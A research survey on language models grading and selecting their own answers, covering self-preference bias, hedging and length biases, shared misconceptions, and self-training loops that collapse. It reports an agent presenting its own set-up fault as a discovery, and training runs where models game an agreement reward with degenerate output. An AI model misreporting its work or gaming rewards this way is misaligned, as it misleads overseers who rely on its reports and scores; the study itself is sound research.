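Lu and colleagues propose that these models check their work while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can notice, those left are mostly ones it can't, so a second check by the same model finds little. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the phrases show only that a model wrote about checking.

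Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Variation in Verification*, when different models did the grading. Graders noticed errors from weak models more often than errors from strong ones, but recognised correct answers from both about equally well. As a self-grading model becomes more capable, its judgement improves but its mistakes also become subtler, so whether selection improves depends on which change is larger.

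Using a different model as the grader doesn't always help. In Jain's test, a stronger model from another family raised selected accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Those differences are too small to generalize from alone, but Suvarna and colleagues found the same pattern on more data. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 recovered 53% of the headroom in Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, compared with 28% when Qwen graded its own. The small models recovered less than a third of the headroom in GLM-5.2's attempts, compared with 74% when GLM-5.2 graded its own.

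Even a strong outside grader can fail on particular models' answers. Kim reports in *SIEVE* that Gemini 3 Flash accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers that Google's small Gemma models gave on GSM8K or a programming test. Models get most GSM8K problems right, so that rate may be based on few wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o was no more useful as a grader than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, including very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong models. Neither grader improved accuracy much in those cases.

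### Seven hundred open problems

All these tests used questions with known answers, but Google DeepMind tried self-grading on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in an online database run by Thomas Bloom. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt, which ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. The research system, Aletheia, was built on Gemini Deep Think and included a verifier that checked proofs written in ordinary mathematical language.

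The verifier passed answers to 212 problems as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded them. They could not settle 12, for example because the question was open-ended, and sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended version of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

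The 137 flawed answers are false accepts. Such a high proportion doesn't by itself prove that the verifier was poor, because correct answers to open problems are rare to begin with. If 5% of the system's answers were correct before checking, the verifier would have to be almost nine times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one for 63 of the 200 accepted answers to be correct. The actual percentage before checking is unknown, because the mathematicians graded only the answers that passed.

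The 50 answers in the second row failed because they solved questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. Their mathematics was valid, so a perfect judge of proofs would have accepted them. Often the system had used a different meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different operations. In other cases the problem statement itself was wrong. For one problem, the database had accurately copied an error from a paper by Erdős.

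Checking a proof against the statement as written can't detect that the statement differs from the intended problem. It may even favour such statements, because many of the unintended versions were trivial, and a short proof of an easy statement is probably more likely to pass than an attempt at the hard problem. Across a large set of questions, the proofs that pass can therefore come disproportionately from questions with faulty wording.

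The last 13 answers also needed human work to interpret. Eight answered problems that already had published solutions. The other five appeared to be new, but three of them solved only part of a problem, and the mathematicians thought none merited a research paper on its own. Finding out whether a solution was already known, and whether it addressed the intended problem, took longer than checking the proofs.

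These figures are a year old, and mathematical systems have become much stronger since. The share of flawed proofs was measured on one system in December 2025 and is a poor estimate for systems in late 2026. Better reasoning should reduce the number of invalid proofs, but it helps less with an ambiguous question if the prompt lacks the information needed to interpret it.

### What separates the favourable cases from the unfavourable ones

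Self-selection tends to work when checking an answer is a different and easier task than finding it, and when the model can do the check. Sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, illustrates both conditions. Song and colleagues tested 288 puzzles on four-by-four grids. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them in single attempts, and filtering its answers with its own judgement raised that to 25.8%. The three smaller versions gained nothing. They apparently could not check even such small grids reliably, although some of them could judge answers to grade-school mathematics problems well enough to improve their results.

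On 3,610 trivia questions, by contrast, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that has learned the wrong capital of a country has no way to discover the error from the answer alone. Lu and colleagues found the same difference between kinds of task across more tests, with larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about science, society and everyday knowledge.

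A model can recognise some facts that it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could produce it, and with enough further training most of them could do both. The gap between recognition and recall therefore appears when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too rarely to recall it, which may explain why the gap was so small on ordinary trivia.

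The researchers found the same pattern in large commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When grading scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share that are correct from 50% to 87%. The 87% figure is probably too high, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores in the test. The model's own wrong answers are scores it already found likely, so it would probably reject fewer of them.

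Self-grading can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to a question, the models began to give the new answer but still judged the old one correct. If a model grades both answers as correct, self-grading can't reliably choose between them.

The kind of error matters along with the kind of task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares P(True) with a score based on the average log-probability of the answer, on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA is the set of common misconceptions described earlier. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance:

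| Model | Science: log-probability | Science: P(True) | Misconceptions: log-probability | Misconceptions: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |

Asking Qwen-7B about its answer was far more informative on the science questions than on the misconceptions. Other models did worse. On the misconceptions, TinyLlama's P(True) score was 0.363, which means that it usually rated its wrong answers above its right ones. A distilled model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 0.614 with log-probability but only 0.494 with P(True). A model may not repeat a slip in reasoning when it checks its answer, but a misconception will usually affect the check too.

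These figures compare answers to different questions, so they are more relevant to deciding which questions to answer than to choosing among candidate answers to the same question. The total log-probability, not averaged over length, was often as good as P(True) or better, and it needed no second pass.

How well self-checking works also depends on the method. Kim asked six small models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, to check their own GSM8K answers with a simple prompt. None became more accurate, and Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points. Checking should be easier on GSM8K than on AIME, so the subject alone can't explain the favourable results of Zhao and colleagues. The model Zhao and colleagues used had many independent attempts at finding an error and could compare rival solutions side by side. Song and colleagues found that different grading methods often disagreed about the same answers, and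 that keeping only answers that passed several methods usually worked better than relying on one.

Large headroom does not guarantee that selection will help. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared selection by a verifier with majority voting on questions about videos, measuring headroom as pass@N minus the accuracy of voting. On one test with about 11 points of headroom, selection beat voting by 9.4 points. On another with about 14 points, selection did slightly worse than voting, but within the margin of error. On a third, where voting was already 91% accurate, selection lowered accuracy by as much as 3.3 points.

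## What raises a self-score besides correctness

Optimism, the part of a self-score that does not come from the answer's quality, has several sources. The harm each does depends partly on whether it raises the scores of all the model's candidates equally. An equal increase matters only when answers have to reach a fixed threshold. But if the increase varies between candidates, a wrong answer can win best-of-N selection because it reads more smoothly or sounds more certain than a correct one.

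Most of the evidence comes from studies in which language models grade or compare answers from many models and sometimes from people. Few of these studies test how a model selects among its own answers.

### Familiar text

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it did not write. The usual summary is *perplexity*. For an answer of n tokens y₁ to yₙ to a prompt x,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

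An answer's perplexity seems to influence the written grade a model gives it, even though the grade is supposed to assess content. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 1/10. Low perplexity means that the text resembles what the model would have written itself. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the one with the highest average log-probability, a score from earlier sections.

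In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) sorted pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often each judge chose the first response. The judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had generated one of the two. A model's own output has low perplexity for that model, so some apparent self-preference may just be a preference for familiar text. Judges may favour low-perplexity text because well-written text also tends to be predictable, which would make probability a useful but unreliable cue to quality.

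Later results suggest that familiarity explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages and reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference. A linear relationship of that strength accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

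Pombal and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference disappears among outputs of similar perplexity. They used a ratio that is above 1 when judges favor their own outputs. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical one. They could not reliably compare outputs at high perplexity because few of the judges' own outputs were in that range.

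Familiarity differs between candidates, so it can change which one best-of-N selects. On many questions the more probable answers are also more often correct, so familiarity isn't always misleading. It hurts selection when the common answer is wrong, as 398 is in the multiplication example.

### A model's own answers

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, distinguished it from *self-recognition*, the ability to tell one's own output from other text. Neither term implies that the model has any notion of itself. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change their self-recognition, self-preference also changed, which suggests a causal link. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points to another possibility, that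 a model rates a certain style highly and writes in that style for the same reason. It would then favour that style no matter who wrote the text.

A strong model may also choose its own answers over a weak model's because they are better, so a test of self-preference has to hold answer quality fixed.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this by keeping each answer the same and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 places. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Four of them show why the choice of measure matters:

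| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher | Rank bias, in places | Score bias, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first most of the time, and its rank bias was a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it would look the most biased by the third column alone. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it scored all answers strictly. A bias in ranking therefore doesn't imply a bias in the scores that a threshold uses.

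When the researchers revealed each answer's author to the judges, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so knowing the author did not cause it. The outside judges were also language models, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher. They can't all have been right, because each judge moved its own answer up and therefore moved others down.

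Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether judges favour their own answers over others of similar quality. Two outside models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar. The matching was approximate, since the two outside models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer from these pairs and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that did not include its answers. Several of the most advanced models clearly favoured their own answers, even though they could reliably tell much better answers from worse ones.

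*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear self-preference in data from an earlier experiment with five models. Each model had described products, research papers and films, then chosen between a model's description and a human's. After Żatuchin adjusted for how attractive each model's descriptions were to all the judges and how strongly each judge favoured model-written text, the preference for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data could reliably detect an effect of about 3.4 points, so a smaller one remains possible. The general preference for model-written text was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

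The measure doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Ansari and colleagues, because both calculations, averaged over all the judges, compare how judges treat their own text with how they treat everyone else's. The models and tasks did differ, and short product descriptions may leave less room for a recognisable style than medical answers do. Żatuchin also shows that treating every choice as independent makes self-preference look statistically certain when most of the variation is between pairs of models. The medical study's interval, 1.18 to 1.26 places, is likewise narrow because the study used many questions, and it is weak evidence of how a ninth model would behave.

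Some apparent self-preference is poor grading. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then repeated the test with another model's inferior answer in place of the judge's. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, how often judges chose these substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-70B chose its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 54.1% of the time and the substitutes about 34%, though on only 20 questions.

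The percentage is so high partly because the earlier measure counted every vote for a judge's own inferior answer as bias, even though a judge choosing at random would cast such votes half the time. The distinction between self-preference and poor grading matters less for self-selection, because selection fails if a model accepts its own wrong answer, even if it would have accepted the same mistake from another model.

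*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. Harmful self-preference persisted on questions that the judge had answered wrongly, but it was weaker in larger models and when the judge reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently help, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after it. Self-preference also varies with the kind of task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models when they revised text to meet checkable instructions.

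Self-preference matters most when a pool mixes answers from several sources. In ordinary best-of-N, the grading model generates every candidate, so a uniform bonus for its own text doesn't change the ranking. The same bonus can change which answer is selected when the pool also contains answers from humans or another model.

### Confident and hedged wording

Two answers can make the same claim with different degrees of confidence, and this can change their scores. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024), all the judges tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that contained phrases expressing certainty or doubt, especially doubt. A plain statement, without "I am certain" or "perhaps", was therefore the least likely to be marked down.

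In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence scores affect reward models by adding a high score to one copy of each RewardBench response and a low score to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the response was the worse one in its RewardBench pair. Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why models trained with such reward models overstate their confidence.

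The training reward can also make a model's confidence more accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small models became more or less overconfident depending on the reward formula. Two models of equal ability can therefore assign very different self-scores to similar answers.

Confidence affects best-of-N when it differs between candidates. Suppose a model answers the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" twice and grades both answers. The scores are invented:

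| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Probably Jupiter. I believe it turns in about ten hours, but I am not certain. | Mercury. It is the smallest planet and the closest to the Sun, so it turns fastest. |
| Correct | Yes | No, Mercury takes about 59 Earth days to turn once |
| Score for content | 7 | 5 |
| Effect of wording | −2.5 | 0 |
| Self-score | 4.5 | 5 |

The grader correctly scores candidate A higher on content, but the penalty for hedging is larger than the difference in content scores. Best-of-2 therefore returns the wrong answer, Mercury, and a threshold of 5 keeps only that answer.

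If a penalty for hedging puts a wrong answer ahead of the correct one, averaging more grades makes the wrong answer win more often. Suppose each grade also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With one grade per candidate, the wrong answer wins about 8% of the time without the penalty and 64% with it. Averaging ten grades per candidate raises the 64% to 87%, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes let the correct answer win.

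One remedy is to rewrite both answers as plain statements before grading, in this case "Jupiter" and "Mercury". But if a model hedges mainly when it is wrong, removing the hedges discards a useful signal, because marking down hedged answers improves selection. Developers can check whether it does by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers to the same questions.

### Length and polish

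Longer answers usually get higher grades. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared in the list. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a scale of 0 to 5. In simulated consultations with patients, answers twice as long ranked up to three places higher.

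A longer medical answer may be better, and completeness was one of the five grading criteria. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that separates length from usefulness. The experimenters paired responses with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the long responses high scores.

If the same association between length and score held among one model's candidates, an 800-word answer would score about 1.2 points more than a 200-word answer. That could outweigh a real difference in quality. Total log-probability favors shorter answers, so switching to it can replace a preference for padded answers with a preference for answers that leave out steps.

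The evidence is mixed on whether length increases self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in longer outputs in both medical and programming tests. Ansari and colleagues found less of it in unusually long answers to physicians' questions, but more in unusually long consultations.

A model may also favor its own answer for its style, regardless of length. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting the scores of three outside models from a judge's score for its own response, and finds that style contributes to the bias. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in one style reduced that study's measured self-preference by a third to a half. Changing the grading instructions has had mixed results. In tests by Yang and colleagues, asking judges to compare one aspect of quality at a time cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. In the medical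 study, judges that scored five criteria before ranking the answers were about as biased as judges that had no criteria.

### Shared misconceptions

Rewording an answer can remove a hedge or a familiar phrase, but it doesn't change the claim. If a model has wrongly learned that Mercury is the fastest-spinning planet, it is likely to accept "Mercury" in any wording, because it relies on the same belief to answer the question and to critique the answer.

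Żatuchin discusses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which self-preference is hard to separate from agreement with a passage's content. Four models each answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and the other written by a model. The models relied on model-written passages about 15 percentage points more when they had written the passages themselves. But a passage a model writes usually matches what the model would have answered without it, so the models may have favoured their own passages for their content, regardless of style.

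Roytburg and colleagues tried to separate the two by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with their main ones, though less precise. Some self-preference therefore seems to remain even when the judge and the other model share a misconception.

Different models often share the same misconceptions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had guessed at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. A few of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, since capable models would also agree if the listed answer were wrong.

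*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors also limit what a group of models can correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The models answered questions and didn't grade answers, but a grader with the same misconception would probably accept the popular wrong option. Agreement may also be lower when each model writes its own answer, because these questions had fixed options and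 many models could choose the same plausible wrong one.

A judge from another model family can have similar biases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 9 judges with 39 models and finds that every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose answers, including mistakes, were more similar to its own. Similar models may also have similar abilities, so such a comparison must account for accuracy before attributing the higher scores to bias.

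When a model grades its own work, it can miss an error because it still holds the assumption that caused it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. This single case involved no numerical self-score, but a grader that made the same assumption would have treated the faulty result as a discovery.

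### The tone of the critique

The experiments above concern how judges respond to an answer and to its author. In self-graded selection, the score also depends on a critique the model has just written. A confident critique might raise the score because the model predicts the score from that text. Or the model's assessment of the answer might determine both the critique's tone and the score, in which case changing the tone would have little effect on the score.

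A direct test would hold the answers fixed and vary only the tone of the critique:

1. Collect questions with known answers and draw eight candidates for each. Keep only the questions with both correct and incorrect candidates.
2. Have the model write a critique of each candidate, without a score.
3. Rewrite each critique in an assured and a hedged version. Have people check that both versions make the same points and reach the same verdict.
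4. Assign one version to each candidate at random. Have the model read the question, answer and critique, then give a score.
5. Repeat the scoring with neutral rewordings that do not change the tone.

For one candidate, the assured version of the critique might read "The method is valid and the addition is correct," and the hedged version "The method seems valid, and the addition is probably correct." Assigning the versions at random within each question matters because making every critique equally assured could raise all the scores without changing which candidate wins.

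The main result would be how often best-of-8 chooses a different candidate when the tone of the critiques changes. Any rewording would change some winners, so the neutral versions provide a baseline. If neutral rewording changes the winner on 10% of questions and a change of tone changes it on 18%, tone accounts for about 8 percentage points. Favourable and unfavourable critiques need separate analysis, because confident praise should raise a score while a confident objection should lower it.

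Researchers would also need to compare the accuracy of the selected answers when the selector sees the original critiques and when it sees critiques rewritten in one common tone. If accuracy rises with the common tone, the original differences in tone were misleading the selector, whereas if it falls, they carried information about correctness. Changing the tone also changes how probable a critique is under the model, so the two versions should have similar perplexity. Otherwise the experiment might measure the effect of familiarity instead of tone.

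## Training on answers the model accepted

When a developer trains a model on answers that the model itself accepted, grading mistakes change the model that writes and grades the next batch. The basic loop has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question in a large set.
2. Have the model grade each answer.
3. Keep the answers that pass, or the highest-scoring answer to each question.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.
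5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) runs the same loop but uses an answer key for step 2, so wrong final answers can't enter the training data. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. A self-graded loop has no correct answer to give, so if the model never writes one itself, any answer it accepts for that question is wrong.

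In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own answers, which it had graded itself. Between the first and third versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to 20%, with GPT-4 as the judge, but its answers also more than doubled in average length. Because judges favor long answers, the win rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers.

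### How errors compound

Suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the new model writes exactly the distribution of answers that the old one accepted. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer to a question by the ratio of the true-accept rate (TAR) to the false-accept rate (FAR) on that question:

odds after k rounds = initial odds × (TAR / FAR)^k

The table follows two questions that the model initially answers correctly 40% of the time:

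| Round | TAR 0.9, FAR 0.6 | TAR 0.6, FAR 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 60% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 16.5% |

The second column could describe a question on which the model has a misconception, so that it rejects many correct answers and accepts most wrong ones. The share of answers it accepts rises on both questions, from 72% to 81% on the first and from 78% to 85% on the second, so a rising acceptance rate is not evidence of improvement. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. If half the questions are of each kind, it rises from 40% to 43% even though the model gets much worse at the second kind.

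In reality the rates change between rounds, even if the grader doesn't. Under the assumptions here, k rounds of training have the same effect as requiring each answer to pass k grades in a single round. So in the earlier example where one wrong answer in ten always passed, accuracy rises for three rounds and then falls. By the fourth round the FAR has risen from 30% to 93%, above the TAR of 90%.

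When the same model answers and grades, training can also change the grader. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model comes to approve almost everything, so the reward rises without any improvement in the answers.

The odds formula also treats each question separately, but fine-tuning on one question affects the answers to others, which can correct errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. What it learned from the correctly graded questions apparently outweighed the effect of the reversed rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

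### Agreement as the reward

Transfer can also spread one wrong answer across many questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among a model's answers as the reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions that reached the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. Agreement is a self-score that needs no critique, and training kept updating it as the model changed.

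A smaller example shows how this reward can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the model draws three answers, each of which is correct with probability 40% and otherwise the same wrong answer. A correct answer is in the majority if at least one of the other two is also correct, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A wrong answer is in the majority with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common and increases its advantage in the next round. If the wrong answers were instead spread over many values, a 40% share would usually be enough for the correct answer to win a vote among many samples.

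Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on each of three sets of problems and tested it on three separate mathematics contests. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the sets, MATH and past AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that from training with true answers.

On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data had a similar result. As accuracy on the test problems fell, the agreement reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because the answers always agree.

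Some of Qwen's early gains under the agreement reward may have had little to do with agreement. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems before.

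Agreement with the majority answer can be a useful reward at first, even when the majority is usually wrong. In work by Zuo and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so varied that few matched a wrong majority, so most of them correctly received no reward. This protection disappears if training makes the wrong answers converge.

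*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. The researchers compared training on majority answers with training on the same answers after masking the wrong ones. Performance remained stable with masking, but without it the majority answers became steadily less accurate, and performance then fell sharply.

The number of problems also matters. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so every attempt earned the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce.

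Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation in which each problem has a parameter of its own and all the problems share another. The shared parameter represents anything that moves all the answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With N problems, each private parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives signal from all of them. More problems therefore give a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers become settled. Collapse begins at about

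critical number of problems = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the random bias at the start, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each answer, and G is larger when the model is less certain of its initial answers. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

In a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory's forecasts for individual runs, made from the network's initial state, were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

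### Gains from one strict round

A self-graded loop doesn't have to run long enough to collapse. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a single round on Qwen3 models. They collected about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, discarded the supplied answers, and had each model write up to eight solutions per question. The same model then made three checks:

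1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question.
2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

In the strictest setting, the model repeated each check five times, and one failure was enough to reject a solution. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average gain, in percentage points, over two tests per subject:

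| Subject | Training on unfiltered solutions | Training with the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +4.2 |

The filter improved the results in every subject, but some of the gain in mathematics and science came from training on the model's own ungraded solutions. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

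Stricter grading helped most when there were plenty of solutions to choose from. These are the average gains in mathematics for each combination:

| Solutions per question | Each check once | Each check three times | Each check five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| 8 | +3.6 | +4.1 | +8.4 |

With only one solution per question, repeating the checks five times probably rejected too much of the training data. The gain of 8.4 points is nearly twice that of any other combination, but it may be partly luck, because the two tests are contests with only a few dozen problems each. The same combination also did best on four other mathematics tests, which the researchers used to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Its average gain on those tests was 5.0 points, compared with 3.8 for unfiltered solutions.

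Two more experiments kept eight solutions and five repetitions. Replacing the three checks with a simple question about whether the solution was correct reduced the gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. The three checks also used four times as many model calls, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

Training on every accepted solution instead of the first one also reduced the gain to 4.9 points. For any single question, both rules give the same expected share of correct solutions. But keeping every accepted solution gives more weight to questions with many accepted solutions, which are often the ones the model already handles well. Lee and Liang suggest this extra weight as one explanation for the smaller gain, along with repetition and weaker solutions that passed the checks.

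The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained less in mathematics and programming and got slightly worse on one science test. Using the same checks to select answers at test time took up to 168 model calls per problem and brought Qwen3-4B to 68.0% and 45.3% on the two mathematics contests. The trained model scored slightly higher, at 69.3% and 46.0%, with one call per problem. Lee and Liang did not test a second round, so their results don't show whether the gains would continue.

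### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

The odds formula implies that a verifier can't lower accuracy if it accepts every correct answer, because TAR/FAR is then at least 1. Similarly, in the simplest reinforcement learning model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), accuracy rises towards 100% if TAR is greater than FAR, drifts if they are equal, and falls towards zero if TAR is smaller. The paper notes that both rates may change during training.

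Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that accuracy can fall even when a fixed verifier never rejects a correct answer. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, decides the reward. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p · (1 − q). It falls whenever

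p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

Suppose the verifier at first accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 90% and 60% of those are wrong, that share falls to 36%, although the reward has nearly doubled.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways that training on accepted answers can make errors more common. First, wrong answers that pass influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the update reinforces common errors more. Second, an update that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones can further raise the probability of accepted errors, for example if those errors share a format with the correct answers. This second effect can also make the errors rarer.

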